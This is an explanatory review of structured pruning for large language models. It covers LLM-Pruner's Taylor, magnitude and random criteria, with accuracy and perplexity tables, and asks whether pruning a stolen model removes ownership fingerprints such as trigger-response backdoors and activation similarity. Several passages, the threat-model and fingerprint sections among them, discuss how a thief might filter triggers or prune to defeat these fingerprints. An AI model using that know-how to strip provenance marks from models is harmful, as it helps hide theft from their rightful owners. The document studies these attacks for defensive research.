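# Structured pruning of large language models: what Taylor, magnitude and random criteria preserve, and what pruning does to ownership fingerprints

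## Structured pruning and ownership fingerprints

Structured pruning shrinks a trained neural network by deleting whole components, such as attention heads or neurons. Developers use it to run large language models with less memory and at lower cost. An ownership fingerprint is a trait of a model, planted or natural, by which the owner can recognise a stolen copy. A thief might prune a stolen model both to make it cheaper to run and in the hope of removing the fingerprint. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes Taylor pruning as the most realistic choice for such a thief. This method ranks components by an estimate of how much the model's predictions would suffer without them.

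### Heads, neurons and the loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Each token passes through the layers as a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, the list has 4,096 entries.

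Every layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads working in parallel, each using four weight matrices to collect information from earlier tokens. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens matter, the value matrix extracts information from them, and the output matrix writes the result back into the token's list of numbers. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. One matrix expands the list into a larger set of intermediate values, called neurons (or "channels" in some papers). A simple nonlinear function transforms each neuron, and another matrix returns the list to its original length. LLaMA-style models add a third matrix, a gate that scales each neuron up or down.

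Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write both blocks in the same form, as a sum of separate contributions:

y = Σₖ mₖ fₖ(X)

Here X is the input to the block, fₖ(X) is what head or neuron k adds, and mₖ is 1 if that head or neuron is kept and 0 if it is pruned. Pruning one removes its term from the sum and leaves the block's other terms unchanged, which is why a model can lose a head and still produce sensible text.

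The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. Each token contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it beforehand, and the loss is the total over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among twelve equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and comparisons make sense only on the same text. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) reports that the intact LLaMA-13B has a perplexity of 11.58 on WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 20.24 on the Penn Treebank, an older collection made up largely of newspaper text.

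### Single weights or whole components

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. The matrix keeps its shape, so ordinary software still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. Special software can store only the remaining weights, but it must also store their positions, which can take more memory than removing the zeros saves. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues, 2026) calculates the memory needed for one matrix of OPT-2.7B, another Meta model. If half the weights remain, each takes 16 bits and its column number takes another 32, so the pruned matrix needs about 1.5 times the memory of the full one. Deleting half of the heads or neurons instead reduces the memory to 0.50 times that of the full matrix.

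On the small Nvidia Jetson computer that Barker and colleagues used, the most fine-grained sparse routines ran slower than ordinary multiplication, even with most of the weights removed. One compromise is to keep exactly two weights in every four, a pattern that some chips have built-in support for. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) lists the need for special software, unreliable speed-ups and no memory savings as drawbacks of fully unstructured pruning.

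Structured pruning avoids the bookkeeping because it removes complete rows and columns. Deleting a head removes its rows from the query, key and value matrices and the matching columns from the output matrix. Deleting a neuron removes a row from the expanding matrix and a column from the contracting one. In a gated model, it also removes a row from the gate. These weights form a coupled group because they must be removed together for the remaining matrices to fit each other. The result is an ordinary dense model with narrower matrices, which runs on the same software as before.

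Ma and colleagues measured memory use and test time on a single Nvidia A5000 graphics card. Removing about 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters cut memory from 12,885 to 10,376 mebibytes and time from 69.3 to 58.6 seconds. With half the parameters removed, the model needed 6,534 mebibytes and 37.5 seconds. Memory fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of parameters, and time fell slightly less.

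Structured pruning is less precise than unstructured pruning because it can only remove whole groups of weights, such as attention heads. Unstructured pruning can remove any set of weights, including all those in a head, so its best choice can never score worse than the best structured one for the same number of weights, as Barker and colleagues point out. *SpenseGPT* (2026) also reports that structured methods are more prone to drops in accuracy when no fine-tuning follows. A head usually contains both useful and useless weights, and the criterion (the rule that scores the groups) determines how many useful weights are removed.

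### Calibration data, pruning ratio and recovery tuning

A criterion that relies on gradients needs some text, called calibration data, on which to compute them. Ma and colleagues used ten random passages from BookCorpus, a public collection of books, and cut each to 128 tokens, so at most 1,280 tokens guided the pruning of a model with billions of parameters. They did not need the original training corpus, which matters for theft because someone who has a model's weights seldom has its training data. Magnitude pruning, which uses only the size of the weights, and random pruning need no text.

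The pruning ratio is the share of a model that is removed, but papers measure that share differently. Ma and colleagues count all parameters, so pruning LLaMA-7B by 20% removes roughly a fifth of them, from 6.74 to 5.42 billion. Barker and colleagues count only the weights in the matrices they are willing to prune, which excludes the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers). Huang and colleagues count heads and neurons. Two models "pruned by 20%" may therefore have lost different shares of their parameters.

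Some experiments follow pruning with recovery tuning, a short round of further training that restores part of the lost quality. Ma and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, on about 50,000 instruction-and-answer examples from the public Alpaca dataset. Two passes through the data took three hours on one graphics card. Perplexity dropped quickly during the first 300 steps and then rose slowly, and they warn that longer training may fit the model to Alpaca at the expense of its other abilities. Many tests of pruning skip recovery tuning to isolate the effect of the deletion, but someone who steals a model has little reason to skip it when it takes only a few hours. Because further training can itself disturb a fingerprint, results with and without recovery tuning are not interchangeable.

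### What the thief has and wants

Large models cost so much to train that stealing one is attractive. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, estimate that training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million GPU hours, which would cost more than $13 million at cloud prices. They describe two ways a model can be stolen. Someone may download an open model, ignore its licence and claim to have trained it from scratch, or an employee or customer may leak a private one.

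Models have been both reused without credit and leaked. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama3-V, which was presented in 2024 as original work but turned out to derive from another group's open model. Its makers withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers. The same year, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, a model that the French company Mistral had shared privately with early customers.

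Researchers generally assume that the thief has the model's weights and can prune them, fine-tune them or merge them with those of another model. He can also screen the questions that reach the model once it is in service. Nasery and colleagues assume that he knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's secret random choices, and that he has no other model of equal quality, because otherwise he would hardly need this one. The owner usually has much less access. If the thief offers the model only as an online service, the owner can do no more than send it questions and read the replies. This is called black-box access, while white-box access means having the weights.

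The thief wants to keep the model's abilities but make the owner's test fail. These aims conflict because deleting most of the model would defeat any fingerprint but leave nothing worth selling. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the thief accepts a slight loss of quality. This seems realistic, but there is no agreed figure for how much loss is slight. A result about a fingerprint under pruning is hard to interpret without a measure of the model's remaining quality at the same pruning ratio.

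### Three kinds of fingerprint

Fingerprints differ from watermarks in the usual sense, which mark the text that a model writes so that readers can tell where it came from. A fingerprint identifies the model itself. (The usage is not settled. Jin and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for methods that leave the model unchanged, and would call some of what follows watermarking.)

Comparing two models' weights directly does not reliably show whether one descends from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports the average distance between the weights of LLaMA2 7B and those of various other models. The distance ran from 0.7 to 189 for models derived from LLaMA2 7B and from 115 to 145 for unrelated models, so no cut-off separates the groups. The comparison is also impossible when a thief offers the model only as an online service, because the owner cannot see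 the weights.

An owner can fingerprint a model before release by fine-tuning it to give a fixed response to a secret trigger. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, the trigger combines classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens with the word "FINGERPRINT", and the response is always the Japanese word for hedgehog. Ten such pairs are enough, mixed with fifty ordinary examples to protect the model's normal behaviour. Training them into a 13-billion-parameter model took under a minute. The odd-looking trigger is a weakness, because a thief can filter out inputs that no ordinary customer would type.

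Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, offer a version that can use ordinary questions, which later papers call HashChain. The owner writes ten questions and runs each of them, joined to the whole set, through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable but repeatable number. The last byte of that number picks one of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely", and the owner trains the model to give that reply to the question. The hash guards against false claims because changing one question reshuffles the replies to all of them, so nobody can invent questions afterwards to match what a model already says.

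ProFLingo leaves the model's weights unchanged and fingerprints it with optimised prompts that elicit a chosen wrong answer. Jin and colleagues put 32 tokens in front of a simple question such as "Where does the sun rise?", and a gradient-guided algorithm replaces them one at a time until the model answers that the sun rises in the north. They built fifty of these queries for Llama-2-7b, each of which took about an hour and a half to find. Models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b gave the chosen wrong answer to between 18% and 58% of the queries, and unrelated models to at most 4%.

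This method doesn't change the model, so an owner can use it after a release or even after a leak. However, it can mistake a closely related model for a copy. For example, queries built for one version of Mistral's 7B model worked 70% of the time on the next version, which was not fine-tuned from the first. Jin and colleagues respond that only the original owner could train such a similar model.

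**Traits read from weights or activations.** *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the activations of the owner's model and the suspect model, which are the intermediate numbers a layer produces while the model reads. It gives both models the same 200 texts, builds a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of texts, and scores how well the two tables agree, with 1 as a perfect match. The table's size depends on the number of texts, not the width of the layer, so the comparison still works on a model that pruning has narrowed. On average, models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.96 against it, and unrelated models scored 0.24. The owner has to see inside the suspect model, which an online service does not normally allow.

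### The fingerprint success rate

For fingerprints that consist of queries and expected replies, the usual measure is the fingerprint success rate, or FSR:

FSR = (number of secret queries that still bring the expected reply) ÷ (number of secret queries)

With ten queries, one lost reply lowers the FSR by ten points. The same FSR can mean different things because each method has its own rule for what counts as proof. *Instructional Fingerprinting* requires 100% by default, while Russinovich and colleagues require only two correct replies out of ten. They estimate that an unrelated model gives any particular reply less than once in a thousand tries, which puts the chance of a false accusation at about 4.5 in 100,000. An FSR of 30% would therefore be enough for Russinovich and colleagues but not for *Instructional Fingerprinting*. For ProFLingo, the rate must be well above that of unrelated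 models.

Xu and colleagues use FSR for a different measure when they test their own fingerprint, which has no fixed replies. The owner trains the model on a set of private texts and later checks whether a suspect model shows signs of having memorised them. FSR is then the share of those texts that pass the check. The threshold is set so that at most 5% of texts the model was not trained on would also pass, so a score near 5% is no evidence of ownership. REEF produces a similarity score instead of an FSR.

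Experiments still need to show which criterion (Taylor, magnitude or random) best preserves a model's abilities at a given pruning ratio, and whether a model that keeps its abilities also keeps its fingerprint. Answering the first question does not answer the second. Calibration text contains none of the owner's secret queries, so a gradient-based criterion would give a low score to a head that served only the fingerprint, and that head would be among the first pruned. If the fingerprint instead depends on the same heads and neurons as ordinary language, a thief could hardly remove it without ruining the model.

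## LLM-Pruner's method: how Taylor, magnitude and random criteria choose what to remove

Most later tests of structured pruning on language models use LLM-Pruner, the toolkit that Ma and colleagues released in 2023. The program identifies groups of weights that must be removed together, scores each group, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Recovery tuning follows as a separate step. The user can set the scoring criterion to L1, L2, random or Taylor. The groups are the same under every criterion, so comparing criteria tests only how well each one ranks them.

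### Finding the coupled groups

Removing one neuron requires matching cuts in the matrices on either side of it, and real networks have many such dependencies. Researchers used to trace them by hand for each architecture, and the resulting schemes rarely worked on others. *DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with LLM-Pruner, automated this work. It treats the network as a graph that links two components if cutting one forces a cut in the other. A program starts from any component and follows the links until it finds no new components.

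LLM-Pruner uses the same idea with two rules. When a neuron is removed, any neuron that gets its input only from that neuron is also removed, because it has no input left. Any neuron that sends its output only to the removed neuron is removed too, because nothing uses its output. LLM-Pruner starts from one neuron, applies the rules to its neighbours and then to theirs, and stops when the group stops growing. A neuron that still has other inputs and outputs stays in the model.

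Under the rules, deleting a head removes weights only from that head's own four matrices. All the heads and feed-forward blocks in the model add their results to the same list of 4,096 numbers for each token, so every entry still receives contributions from the others after one head is removed. In LLaMA-7B, a head is a group of about 2.1 million weights, and a feed-forward neuron is a group of 12,288, with 4,096 in each of three matrices.

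Ma and colleagues also tried pruning without the groups. They scored and cut each matrix separately, so the rows removed from one matrix no longer corresponded to the columns removed from the next, and the surviving neurons fed into the wrong weights. Perplexity on WikiText2 was 68,378, compared with 19.09 when they pruned by group, and recovery tuning lowered it only to 13,307. Before tuning, the mismatched model did worse than one that gave all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary equal probability, which would have a perplexity of 32,000.

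### Blocks and channels

Ma and colleagues call deleting heads and neurons the "block" strategy. Their alternative, the "channel" strategy, deletes entries from the list of 4,096 numbers that represents each token. Every block in every layer takes that list as input and adds its result back to it, so the list must have the same length throughout the model. Deleting one entry therefore removes a row or column from each matrix in all 32 layers and a column from the embedding table, about 1.6 million weights in total.

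At 20% pruning, the two strategies produce models of nearly the same size, 5.39 billion parameters for channel and 5.42 billion for block, but the channel version performs much worse. Ma and colleagues removed groups from one layer at a time and found that performance fell most when the layer was near the beginning or the end of the model. They attribute the gap between the strategies to this, since block pruning can leave those layers intact, while each channel removed by channel pruning runs through every layer.

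### Magnitude and random scores

For a group G, the two magnitude scores are:

L1(G) = Σ |w|

L2(G) = √(Σ w²)

Magnitude pruning scores each group by a sum over its weights and deletes the groups with the lowest totals. A weight close to zero adds little to any sum it enters, so removing it should barely change the model's output. However, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because a small weight can be necessary for low error.

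Magnitude scores have a further problem in gated models such as LLaMA. Multiplying a neuron's row in the expanding matrix by 10 and dividing its column in the contracting matrix by 10 leaves the model's output exactly the same for every text. If the neuron's weights in each of its three matrices had an L2 norm of 1, this change raises its L2 score from 1.73 to 10.05. A magnitude score therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide a neuron's strength between matrices, which doesn't affect what the neuron contributes.

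Random pruning removes the same number of groups, chosen at random. It serves as the baseline, since a criterion that does no better gives no useful information about which groups matter.

### Deriving the Taylor score

The most direct way to find out how much a group matters is to delete it, measure the loss on some text and put it back. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) call this the oracle criterion in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. LLaMA-7B has 11,008 neurons and 32 heads in each layer, or more than 350,000 groups in total, and each would need its own run through the calibration text. The Taylor score avoids these runs by estimating how much the loss would change.

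Consider a single weight w and hold all the others fixed. Let L(w) be the loss on the calibration text. The gradient g is the slope of the loss at the current value, in other words how fast the loss rises as w increases. The second derivative h is the curvature, or how fast that slope itself changes. A Taylor expansion uses both to predict the loss after the weight has moved by a small amount δ:

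L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½hδ²

To delete the weight is to set it to zero, which means δ = −w. Substituting this gives the predicted change in the loss:

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −gw + ½hw²

The first-order Taylor score leaves out the curvature term and ignores the sign:

importance of w = |g × w|

A weight scores high if it is large, if the loss is steep in its direction, or both. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g for every weight in one backward pass per text. The score also avoids the rescaling problem. If a weight grows tenfold while its partner shrinks tenfold, the first weight's gradient shrinks tenfold and the product of weight and gradient stays the same.

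Taking the absolute value of gw protects weights whose removal is predicted to change the loss a lot in either direction. The alternative is to keep the sign and favor deleting weights with positive gw, because the loss is predicted to fall without them. Molchanov and colleagues compared the two approaches on image networks and got better accuracy with the absolute value. A plausible reason is that a large predicted fall on a small sample of data shows that the model's output depends heavily on the weight, but does not guarantee a similar fall on other data.

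### Why keep the gradient and drop the curvature?

The idea of scoring weights with a Taylor expansion of the loss goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), but Le Cun, Denker and Solla dropped the first-order term gw, which LLM-Pruner keeps. They assumed that training had brought the network to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction, so they scored each weight by the second-order term ½hw². On a network of 2,578 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, deleting weights by this score raised the error far less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same graph.

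The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has an entry for every pair of weights. It had 6.5 million entries for Le Cun and colleagues' small network and would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ for LLaMA-7B. They kept only the diagonal, which contains each weight's own curvature. Computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient, but it ignores interactions between weights.

Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term instead. They pruned whole channels of image networks and multiplied the gradient by the channel's output, whereas LLM-Pruner multiplies it by the weights. Their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute its scores, though they acknowledge that a better one might be only 50% slower. A later study of image networks, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), found that the first-order estimate agrees well with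 the actual change in loss when a neuron is removed.

Ma and colleagues justify the first-order term for language models by arguing that the gradient g is close to zero only on data the model was trained to fit. Their calibration passages do not come from LLaMA's training corpus, so they expect g to be clearly different from zero. Two other papers support the narrower claim that the term does not vanish. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are rare in image networks and that including the first-order term significantly improves the choice of channels. *The LLM Surgeon*, by van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, assumes a zero gradient but adds an optional correction because the assumption may not hold in practice.

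Other researchers disagree. In *LLM-BIP*, Wu (2024) argues that the gradients of a well-trained model are close to zero and therefore unreliable, and proposes a score that needs no gradients. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) also treats the gradient as negligible when it derives its second-order score, arguing that removing one neuron from a large network hardly changes the loss.

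Pruning depends only on the order of the scores, so it would remove the same groups if every gradient were ten times smaller. Noise is a more serious concern than small gradients. Training brings the average gradient over the corpus close to zero, but the gradient on any 1,280 tokens will differ from zero even if those tokens come from the corpus. A nonzero gradient therefore doesn't prove that the score measures importance, and another ten passages might produce a somewhat different ranking. The better argument for the Taylor score is that it did less damage than magnitude or random pruning on most models that Ma and colleagues tested.

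Molchanov and colleagues partly address the noise problem by taking the absolute value for each example before averaging. A component's gradient may average to zero even if it is strongly positive on one example and strongly negative on another. Their score grows with the spread of the gradient, so it does not disappear along with the mean. LLM-Pruner's first-order score lacks this protection because it combines the gradients from the ten passages before taking the absolute value. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 2 on one passage and −2 on another, the gradients cancel and the weight scores zero, although the loss on both passages depends on it.

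The toolkit also offers a second-order score that avoids this. It replaces the curvature with the sum of the squared gradients from the separate passages, a shortcut that comes from a statistical quantity called Fisher information. With gⱼ for the gradient on passage j, the score becomes:

importance of w = |gw − ½ Σⱼ (gⱼw)²|

Squares cannot cancel, so the weight in the example now scores 1 instead of 0. Ma and colleagues found the second-order version slightly better on most models but still recommend the first-order one, which is competitive and needs less computation. The instructions published with their code list four Taylor variants, and the default mixes the first-order and second-order terms. When a paper reports only that it used LLM-Pruner's Taylor option, the exact formula is uncertain.

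### From weights to groups: a worked example

A head contains millions of weights, and the program has to turn their products into one score. LLM-Pruner can do this in two ways. The vector-wise score adds up gradient times weight over the group's weights in a matrix and then takes the absolute value. The element-wise score takes the absolute value for each weight and then adds:

vector-wise = |Σ gw|

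element-wise = Σ |gw|

Take three groups of two weights each, and suppose that the program has to delete one of them.

| Group | Weights | Gradients | L1 | L2 | Gradient × weight | Element-wise Taylor | Vector-wise Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, −0.1 | 3, 2 | **0.30** | **0.22** | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 1, −0.8 | 0.1, 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 0.1, −0.04 | **0.14** | 0.06 |
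| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.00 | **0.00** |

The lowest score in each column is in bold. L1 and L2 pruning delete A, which has the smallest weights, although the loss is steepest there. Element-wise Taylor pruning deletes B, which has the largest weights, because the loss is almost flat in their direction. Vector-wise Taylor pruning deletes C because its two products add up to zero. Random pruning deletes each group one time in three.

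For C, the two Taylor scores are as far apart as they can be. If both weights are removed at once, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is zero, so the vector-wise score follows the derivation more closely. But this zero is the difference between two large numbers, so a small relative error in either one matters. If one of the two products were 20% too low, the true difference would be 0.1, which is more than B's 0.06, and C would no longer be the least harmful group to delete. The element-wise score is more conservative because it never cancels one weight's effect against another's, but it overrates groups whose effects do cancel. Ma and colleagues got better accuracy from the element-wise score on LLaMA and Vicuna (a chat model built from LLaMA), and from the vector-wise score on the Chinese-English model ChatGLM.

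The example puts both weights of each group in one matrix. A real group has weights in three or four matrices, and LLM-Pruner calculates a vector-wise score for each matrix, then combines the scores. If C's two weights were in different matrices, each would score 0.5, and the scores would add up to 1 instead of canceling.

The last step is to combine the scores from the separate matrices. Ma and colleagues tried adding them, multiplying them, taking the largest, and using only the score of the last matrix in the group. The last-matrix rule is based on the idea that deleting that matrix's share of the group already removes everything the group computed. On LLaMA-7B, taking the largest gave the lowest perplexity on WikiText2 (62.59), just ahead of adding (66.13). The last-matrix rule gave the best accuracy on all three question-answering tests in the comparison but by far the worst perplexity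 (130.00). They chose adding as a compromise.

Fang and colleagues point out a flaw in adding scores from different layers. Typical weight sizes can vary greatly between layers, so the scores may not be comparable and their sum may mean little. Their remedy is to train the network so that all the weights in an unimportant group shrink towards zero together. LLM-Pruner does no such training, since part of its appeal is that it prunes a finished model in minutes.

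### The standard settings

For LLaMA, the gradients come from the ten BookCorpus passages of 128 tokens described earlier. The program then ranks the groups within each module, comparing neurons only with others in the same feed-forward block and heads only with others in the same attention block. In LLaMA-7B, a 25% cut removes the 2,752 lowest-scoring of the 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward block and 8 of the 32 heads in each attention block.

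Ma and colleagues advise leaving the first three layers and the last one unpruned. To remove 20% of the parameters, they spare slightly more, pruning only layers 5 to 30 of the 32. To remove 50%, they cut 60% of the groups in layers 4 to 30.

LLM-Pruner removes a smaller share of parameters than of groups because the unpruned layers and the embeddings keep all their weights. A layer of LLaMA-7B has about 202 million weights in its attention and feed-forward matrices, so a 25% cut removes about 51 million. Across 26 layers, this removes 1.32 billion parameters and reduces the model from 6.74 to 5.42 billion, or by 19.5%. The user sets the share of groups to remove, so entering 0.20 removes only 15% to 16% of the parameters.

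Ranking within modules, or local ranking, guarantees that every pruned layer loses the same share. Global ranking puts all the groups in the model into one list and can cut some layers much harder than others. Ma and colleagues expected scores from different layers to be hard to compare, for much the same reason that Fang and colleagues give, and their test slightly favoured local ranking. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 56.69% with local ranking and 56.49% with global. Perplexity was better with local ranking on WikiText2 (19.09 against 20.84) and worse on the Penn Treebank (34.21 against 32.86). Because the results are so close, the main practical benefit of local ranking is a more regular model. The drawback is that if a layer contains 32 useful heads, local ranking still removes eight of them, even when another layer has more than eight that the model could do without.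 Van der Ouderaa and colleagues chose global ranking for this reason and cut most where they estimated it would do the least harm.

### The cost of gradients

Magnitude pruning only needs to load the model and add up its weights. The Taylor score also needs a backward pass, which stores a gradient for each weight along with intermediate results from the forward pass. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2024), in *MINI-LLM*, measured the peak graphics memory needed to prune LLaMA-7B by 20%. LLM-Pruner's Taylor score took 40 GB, while L1 and L2 took 21.6 GB each. Recovery tuning fits on a 24 GB consumer card, so the hardware needed for the whole procedure depends on the scoring step. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, also treat memory use as the main drawback of the standard Taylor score, and both papers propose ways to estimate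 the gradient with less memory.

The extra memory that Taylor scores require is a small obstacle for a 7-billion-parameter model. LLM-Pruner computes the scores on the CPU by default, so it needs ordinary memory rather than an expensive graphics card, and Ma and colleagues report that the pruning step takes three minutes. Anyone able to run a stolen model of this size could probably also prune it with Taylor scores. The extra memory matters more for larger models because the gradients grow in proportion to the number of weights.

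### A local estimate for a large change

A Taylor expansion is accurate near the point where it is taken, but pruning moves the model far from that point. The standard procedure sets more than a billion weights to zero at once.

Ignoring curvature can give the estimated change in loss the wrong sign. Suppose a weight w = 0.5 has gradient g = 1 and second derivative h = 6. Based on the first-order term alone, deleting the weight would lower the loss by 0.5. The curvature term adds ½ × 6 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the loss actually rises by 0.25.

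Each score also misses interactions, because it estimates the effect of removing one weight or group while everything else stays. If two heads collect the same information and the model manages well with either one, both may get low scores and the program may delete both. The loss then jumps despite the low scores.

Le Cun and colleagues measured this on their small network by comparing the total score of the deleted weights with the real increase in error. The two agreed well until about 800 weights, or 30% of the network, had been deleted. After that, the error grew faster than predicted, because interactions between weights mattered more as more weights were deleted, and because the later deletions involved larger weights, for which the approximation is poorer. The 30% figure comes from a digit recogniser pruned with second-order scores and does not transfer to a language model, but both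 causes apply to language models too.

The usual remedy is to prune in steps. Molchanov and colleagues removed one channel at a time, fine-tuned the network and recalculated the scores before removing the next. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues prune language models in several rounds for the same reason. They argue that the Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, so they update the remaining weights and estimate the curvature again after each round. Each round requires computing new gradients. In its usual setting, LLM-Pruner scores the groups once, deletes a quarter of them from each pruned layer in a single step, and relies on recovery tuning to repair the damage caused by errors in the estimate.

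## LLM-Pruner's results: accuracy and perplexity under each criterion

The belief that Taylor pruning preserves more of a language model than magnitude or random pruning comes largely from tests in the LLM-Pruner paper (Ma et al., 2023). Ma and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B, Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM-6B under several criteria, then measured accuracy on sets of questions and, for every model except ChatGLM, perplexity on WikiText2 and the Penn Treebank.

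All seven question sets offer fixed answers. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA offers two ways of doing an everyday task, and WinoGrande offers two candidates to fill a gap in a sentence. HellaSwag gives four possible endings to a short description. ARC-easy, ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, nearly all with four answers. The test software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answers and counts the most probable one as its choice.

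These tests don't cover long answers, code or extended reasoning, which later experiments on Llama 3 examine. Ma and colleagues noticed that pruned models sometimes repeated words or produced meaningless sentences, especially in longer passages. All four models date from early 2023, so the results may not carry over to newer ones.

### The comparison on LLaMA-7B

The main experiment removed about 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters, with no recovery tuning. The table's last column shows what share of the unpruned model's lead over guessing remained after pruning.

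| Criterion | Perplexity, WikiText2 | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Mean accuracy (%) | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 12.62 | 22.14 | 63.25 | 100% |
| Taylor, element-wise, first-order | 19.09 | 34.21 | 56.69 | 76% |
| Taylor, element-wise, second-order | 19.77 | 36.66 | 56.82 | 77% |
| Taylor, vector-wise | 22.28 | 41.78 | 53.25 | 64% |
| Random | 27.51 | 43.19 | 52.69 | 62% |
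| L2 | 582.41 | 1022.17 | 42.65 | 25% |

On this model, L2 pruning did far worse than random pruning. The toolkit also offers L1, but Ma and colleagues report no results for it. L1 might also have done worse than random pruning, because both criteria favour keeping groups with large weights.

Taylor pruning's advantage over random pruning depends on how the program adds up the scores within a group. The vector-wise version, which lets positive and negative effects cancel, beat random pruning by only 0.56 points, while the element-wise version beat it by 4. The table has one result for random pruning and no range over repeated draws, so the 0.56-point difference could easily be due to chance.

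Element-wise Taylor pruning beat random pruning on six of the seven question sets, by the widest margin on HellaSwag (66.80% against 56.26%). The exception was BoolQ, where random pruning scored 61.83%, L2 59.66% and Taylor 57.06%. About 62% of the correct answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have beaten all three.

### Accounting for lucky guesses

Ma and colleagues report that LLM-Pruner keeps 89.8% of the original performance without tuning. They got this figure by dividing the 56.82% accuracy of the second-order version by the unpruned model's 63.25%. The calculation gives a pruned model credit for questions it could answer by chance. Three of the sets have two answers per question and four have four, so pure guessing would average:

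(3 × 50 + 4 × 25) ÷ 7 = 35.7%

By the same division, a model that guessed every answer would keep 56% of the original performance, and the L2-pruned model would keep 67%. Subtracting the guessing rate first gives a better picture:

lead kept = (pruned accuracy − 35.7) ÷ (unpruned accuracy − 35.7)

The unpruned model scores 27.5 points above guessing. Element-wise Taylor pruning preserves 21.0 of those points, random pruning 17.0 and L2 pruning 6.9. Taylor pruning therefore removes about a quarter of the ability these tests can measure, rather than a tenth. The criteria rank in the same order on either scale, and also if the baseline for BoolQ is 62% instead of 50%, in which case Taylor keeps 75% of the lead, random 59% and L2 20%.

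### Other models and deeper cuts

The table below gives mean accuracy in the other experiments that compared the criteria. "Taylor" here means the first-order score. Ma and colleagues did not report a vector-wise result for LLaMA-13B.

| Model and share of parameters removed | Unpruned | L2 | Random | Taylor, vector-wise | Taylor, element-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 62.78 | 40.41 | 52.18 | 52.81 | 56.25 |
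| LLaMA-13B, 20% | 64.97 | 51.08 | 57.09 | n/a | 61.79 |
| LLaMA-13B, 20%, after recovery tuning | 64.97 | 62.12 | 59.78 | n/a | 64.02 |
| ChatGLM-6B, 10% | 47.05 | 42.43 | 45.24 | 46.16 | 36.45 |
| LLaMA-7B, 50% | 63.25 | 39.29 | 37.75 | 40.45 | 42.13 |
| Vicuna-7B, 50% | 62.78 | 37.19 | 37.95 | 40.41 | 41.72 |

Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, and its results are nearly the same as LLaMA-7B's, so they add little independent evidence that the ranking holds in general. LLaMA-13B degraded less than LLaMA-7B under every criterion. L2 pruning raised its perplexity on WikiText2 from 11.58 to 61.15, a much smaller increase than on the 7B model, but random pruning (19.24) and Taylor pruning (16.01) still did better.

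The ranking reversed on ChatGLM-6B. Element-wise Taylor pruning was the worst method, although the model was pruned only half as heavily. It scored 36.45% on the six datasets in this test, which left out BoolQ, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Random pruning kept most of the unpruned model's lead over guessing, and vector-wise Taylor pruning kept slightly more. Ma and colleagues report the failure without explaining it. ChatGLM differs from LLaMA in architecture and training data, and they also calibrated it on everyday conversations instead of books, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

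The variant that did best on LLaMA may be the worst choice for an unfamiliar model. But pruning takes minutes, so a thief could try both variants and keep the better model.

At 50% pruning, LLaMA-7B performed close to chance under every criterion. Its average accuracy ranged from 37.75% to 42.13%, while a model that guessed on six sets and always answered "yes" on BoolQ would get 37.4%. The vector-wise model scored 62.17% on BoolQ and 27.25% on HellaSwag, which is what one would expect if it answered "yes" to nearly every BoolQ question and guessed on HellaSwag.

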